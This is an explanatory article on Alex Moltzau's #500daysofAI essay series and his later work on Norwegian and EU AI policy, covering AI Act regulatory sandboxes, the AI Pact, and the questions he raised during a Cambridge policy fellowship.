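# Alex Moltzau's #500daysofAI essay series

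## What was #500daysofAI, and what did it cover?

#500daysofAI was a series of daily essays on artificial intelligence that Alex Moltzau published on Medium, apparently in 2019 and 2020. Moltzau is now setting up a government AI unit at the Norwegian Digitalisation Agency, according to the Centre for Science and Policy's *Alex Moltzau*, a University of Cambridge profile, and before that he worked at the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that helps to carry out the EU's 2024 AI Act. His background takes in anthropology, data science, programming and design, as his guest biography for the Society for Cultural Anthropology's *Anthropology and Algorithms*, a podcast episode, records.

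The format was one essay a day for 500 days. Anyone can publish on the website Medium, so a writer there can keep to a daily schedule without waiting for an editor to accept each piece. Medium also hosts publications, which are collections of essays with their own editors and followers. While the series ran, these included Towards Data Science. An essay placed there could reach people who did not follow its writer, but it is not established how many of Moltzau's essays ran there, if any.

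The evidence for the series' dates and purpose comes from a retrospective called "1000 Days of Artificial Intelligence?", not from the daily essays. The only known text of the retrospective is an unsigned, undated excerpt on an aggregator, a site that collects material from elsewhere. Its writer looks back on 500 days of AI, before Christmas 2020. This fits Moltzau's project closely enough that he is probably the author, but confirming it would require a signed copy.

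If the retrospective is his, the series began no later than mid-August 2019. If 24 December 2020 was the five-hundredth day, the first was 13 August 2019. The series may have begun weeks or months before that if it finished earlier, or if Moltzau was counting essays rather than days and missed some days. In any case, the 500 days were over nearly two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

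In the retrospective, Moltzau is modest about the results, reporting a sense of how widely people discussed and applied AI, and "at least the intention to get an understanding of the field". This sounds like someone learning a subject in public rather than claiming expertise. The number of essays is not a good reason to treat them as a body of research.

The excerpt also does not show how much space Moltzau gave to ethics, policy, climate or industry news, or what he argued about them, though a broad survey of AI in those years could well have covered them all. His biography hints at an interest in climate. The OECD's *Alex Moltzau* lists him in an expert group on computing and climate, and notes that his first master's thesis, in social data science at the University of Copenhagen, mapped sustainable AI. But the profile does not date the thesis, and an interest he pursued as a student or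 an adviser is poor evidence of what he wrote for Medium on a given day.

There is also no dated figure for the readership. No numbers are available for how many people followed Moltzau on Medium, how often they opened the essays, or how many later works cite them. One of these numbers could not stand in for another, because followers may not open the essays and later works may not cite even an essay with many views.

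The two institutional profiles do not mention the series. Neither does the Centre for Science and Policy's *Policy Fellowship for Alex Moltzau*, a page for his visit to Cambridge in March 2025, although it highlights one publication, a 2024 article in the *Harvard Data Science Review*. Short official biographies leave out a lot, and a blog from several years earlier is an obvious thing to cut, so the omission is only weak evidence that few people read the series.

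## How does the series relate to Moltzau's later policy work?

No source credits the essays with any of Moltzau's appointments, and the dates make it less likely that the essays led to his policy career. At a workshop of the United Nations' Internet Governance Forum in June 2025, Moltzau said that he had worked on national AI policy in Norway for five years and had then spent a year in Brussels, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *WS #294 AI Sandboxes Responsible Innovation in Developing Countries* (2025). If he moved directly from one job to the other, the Norwegian work began in about the middle of 2019, roughly when the daily essays seem to have begun. "Five years" is a round figure from a three-minute introduction, so it cannot establish which came first, but he was probably already working in the field, or just entering it, when he wrote the essays.

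### Policy work in Norway

For at least part of those five years, Moltzau worked at the Norwegian Artificial Intelligence Research Consortium (NORA), the country's largest research collaboration on AI, machine learning and robotics. He led its coordinating work on policy and ethics, according to the Centre for Science and Policy. He also mapped Norway's AI research and the government's uses of AI, project by project.

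According to his two Cambridge profiles, Moltzau also had a role in some large national decisions. He helped start the "AI billion", the largest funding scheme for AI research in Norway's history, and did early work that led to a national plan for AI in health care. He sat on the committee that managed an agreement on AI between Norway and the US Department of Energy. He also belonged to a Nordic expert group on ethical AI, which wrote a policy paper for the region's prime ministers.

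Profiles like these tend to be based on information from their subjects, and "helped" can describe many levels of involvement. For the AI billion, the profile mentions "active policy work across the AI community and government", which sounds more like persuading people than designing the scheme.

Moltzau's Norwegian experience closest to his later job was with a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which developers test a system with guidance from a regulator. Norway's data protection authority set one up in 2020 under the country's national AI strategy, according to the Datasphere Initiative's *Sandboxes and AI innovation in Europe*. Moltzau told the 2025 workshop that he had often been involved in this sandbox. It dealt with privacy, but all its cases concerned AI, and it produced many exit reports describing the results of each project. The sandbox's connection to his work in Brussels is much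 better documented than any connection with the essays, even though it opened while the series was still running or just after it ended.

### The AI Act and the European AI Office

Moltzau joined the European AI Office "the day it went live", according to the Centre for Science and Policy. He dates this to mid-2024. Norway's Ministry of Digitalisation and Governance lent him to the European Commission as a seconded national expert. He worked in the unit for AI regulation and compliance, where he also helped with recruitment, events and contacts with industry while the office was getting started.

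The law behind this work is the AI Act, which sets duties according to risk. The European AI Office's *EU AI Act*, a slide deck from the first half of 2025 with Moltzau's name on the last slide, explains the risk levels to a Norwegian audience. The Act bans some practices, such as social scoring. It allows high-risk systems, for instance in employment or medical devices, but their developers must meet requirements on matters such as data quality, record keeping and human oversight. Chatbots that could pass for people must be disclosed as AI. The Act sets no rules for spam filters or AI in video games.

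The EU's AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The Council and the European Parliament added this chapter to the Commission's 2021 proposal during negotiations, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). The AI Office oversees these models, while national authorities supervise AI systems.

Moltzau himself worked mainly on sandboxes, according to his speaker biography for *Elevating AI Oversight*, a CPDP conference panel in May 2025. The Act requires every member state to set up at least one AI regulatory sandbox or take part in a joint one. Companies join voluntarily. The aims include giving developers legal certainty, speeding up access to the single market and helping regulators learn from the tests, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026).

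The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* explains the procedure. A company with a system that is not yet on the market agrees a plan with the national authority, covering objectives, timetable, methods and safeguards. It then develops and tests the system under supervision for a limited time. Afterwards it can use the documents from the sandbox to help show that it complies with the Act. If it follows the authority's guidance in good faith, it is exempt from administrative fines for violations during the test. It remains liable for any damage to third parties, which some critics expect to deter developers.

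The Act leaves much of the detail to an implementing act, in which the Commission sets rules for how a law works in practice. Moltzau co-wrote the draft, according to the Centre for Science and Policy. Fabio Seferi, a doctoral researcher visiting the AI Office, contributed to the preparations in the second half of 2024, according to IDSF's *Speaker Profile*. Moltzau also coordinated a subgroup on sandboxes within the AI Board, where member states' representatives advise on the Act. Because other people also worked on the draft, it would be a mistake to read any particular provision as his personal view. Moltzau told the June 2025 workshop that the draft would be open for public comment that autumn, and the Commission opened the consultation in December.

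At the workshop, Moltzau argued for sandboxes mostly as a source of evidence. He said regulators were still learning about AI and would make better policy if they could see whether products worked as intended. He also called exit reports crucial to getting value from a sandbox, which fits his experience in Norway.

There is less evidence that sandboxes achieve their aims than this case suggests. Supporters often cite the British financial regulator's sandbox, whose participants later raised significantly more capital than comparable firms outside it, as The Regulatory Review reports. That is good for the firms, but it does not show that their products were safer or that the regulator wrote better rules.

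### The AI Pact

Moltzau's other main task was the AI Pact, a Commission initiative in which organisations prepare for the AI Act before its duties apply to them. Organisations that join get access to resources such as webinars on the Act, and they can also sign voluntary pledges. According to the Centre for Science and Policy, the Pact had more than 3,200 members and more than 230 pledgers when Moltzau left the AI Office, so only about one member in fourteen had made a pledge. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among the companies at the launch.

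His two profiles describe his part in the Pact differently. The page for his March 2025 visit refers to work on the Pact "including gathering the signatories of the commitments". According to the later profile, he put the Pact together, worked directly with the Commissioner's team, and helped to launch it. Both accounts could be true, but the narrower one is safer to rely on. The Pact's membership and number of pledges don't show how much any company changed what it did.

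### The questions he took to Cambridge

In March 2025, while he was still at the AI Office, Moltzau spent two days in meetings at Cambridge as a policy fellow. He met specialists in law, computing and public policy, and a researcher at Microsoft. He brought six questions, which the Centre for Science and Policy published with his timetable. The questions show his interests but not his positions, since people on either side of the argument could have asked most of them.

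Two of Moltzau's questions concern the AI Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, meaning one large enough to affect the whole EU. Moltzau asked how scientists and policymakers would discuss the panel's work on these alerts. He also asked whether general-purpose models would dominate the panel's discussions in the coming years, or whether narrower AI and the high-risk uses that matter to member states would get more attention.

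The second of these was a good question to ask in 2025. His slides from about that time gave August 2026 as the date for most of the high-risk rules and August 2025 as the expected date for the technical standards meant to help companies follow them. The standards bodies missed their deadline and had published only one of the standards by October 2026. The EU has since postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service.

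Enforcement for general-purpose models went ahead. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission, whose evaluation unit had 36 staff, would be able to demand access to frontier models, the most capable ones, from 2 August 2026. General-purpose models have therefore come first, at least in the timetable. But the timetable does not show how the scientific panel spends its time, and the late standards are one of the official reasons for the postponement.

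Moltzau also asked what the interactions between the Commission's departments could teach people about science and policy under the AI Act. Another of his questions was how the AI Office was dealing with environmental concerns along the AI value chain, which runs from making the hardware to using the finished system. He wanted to know how these concerns entered the detailed rules that the Commission writes under the Act. He had already mapped sustainable AI in his first master's thesis.

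One of the remaining two questions was how the relationship between sandboxes and other AI policies differs from state to state. The other was how to make sandboxes more inclusive by learning from the "global majority", the peoples of Africa, Asia, Latin America and elsewhere who make up most of the world's population. He wanted solutions that would benefit a wider range of citizens and not repeat a history of exploitation through technology.

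He later took a mild position on this last subject. He told the workshop in June 2025 that "it's not necessarily true that Europe has all the best solutions", and he encouraged listeners around the world to comment on the draft rules.

Other speakers at the workshop showed how much harder sandboxes can be to set up in poorer countries. Jimson Olufuye, advisory council chair of an alliance of African technology associations, said that fewer than ten African countries had an AI strategy. Morine Amutorine, head of the Datasphere Initiative's work on African sandboxes, said that regulators often lacked clear legal authority to run one and money was also a problem. Natalie Cohen of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, added that the products sandboxes had helped bring to market were mainly from larger companies. Even a sandbox that is free to enter may therefore leave out the people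 Moltzau was asking about.

These concerns may not have begun in the essays. The questions date from more than four years after the 500 days ended, and by then Moltzau had a job that would have raised most of them anyway.

### Academia's role in the sandboxes

Moltzau's 2024 article in the *Harvard Data Science Review* is about the importance of working with academia within AI regulatory sandboxes, according to a one-line description from the Centre for Science and Policy that does not give his reasons. He contributed in a personal capacity to the Datasphere Initiative's *Sandboxes for AI* (2025). He was also one of eight co-authors, several of them from the University of Oulu in Finland, of *What to Expect from the Upcoming EU AI Act Sandboxes* (2025), a panel report by Lanamäki, Väyrynen and colleagues.

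There is a reasonable case for involving universities. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, identifies three challenges for member states: building capacity, coordinating the authorities involved, and making sandboxes attractive to companies. Universities could help most with capacity, because they employ people who know how to test AI systems and judge the quality of those tests. A small national regulator may have few such people. Universities could help much less with coordination, which depends on how governments divide responsibilities.

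Involving academics might even make it harder to attract companies, because researchers usually want to publish what they find, while companies worry about their trade secrets. Moltzau spoke on a panel in May 2025 whose list of questions included the protection of intellectual property and confidential information, and any arrangement with a university would have to deal with that issue.

So far there has been very little chance to try the idea under the AI Act. The original deadline for national sandboxes was 2 August 2026. The Regulatory Review reports that in May 2026, when only one of the 27 member states had an operating sandbox, the Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed to give the others another year. That state was probably Spain, which Moltzau's slides had presented as the leader.

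The provisional deal is now law. The Council had given its final approval by the end of June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and the new deadline is 2 August 2027. The delay doesn't weaken the case for working with academics. It may even help, because an authority that is still designing its sandbox can give a university a role from the start, which is easier than adding one later. But the Act's sandboxes have not yet produced enough results to show whether academic partners make them work better.

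Governments are still interested in regulatory sandboxes. On 4 December 2026 the EU member states agreed common principles for all such sandboxes, not only those for AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). The principles encourage cross-border sandboxes, which Moltzau had recommended for fields such as transport and health at the 2025 workshop. They also include guidance on collecting and analysing the results of experiments, work that academics could well do. The principles are not binding, but Divissenko argues in *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (2026) that the Commission's proposal for them was more ambitious than it looked and could help build a shared European culture of innovation.

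### Back to Norway

Moltzau had left Brussels by then. At some point after the June 2025 workshop, he returned to Norway for his present job at KI Norge, the government's AI unit. The Centre for Science and Policy gives his title as co-rapporteur on AI compute, and he now works on national computing capacity, meaning the chips and data centres that a country has for training and running AI models. This work differs from sandboxes, but it is closely related to the Cambridge question he was asking while in Brussels, about how regulators deal with AI's environmental impact. The two are connected because data centres account for much of the electricity that AI uses.
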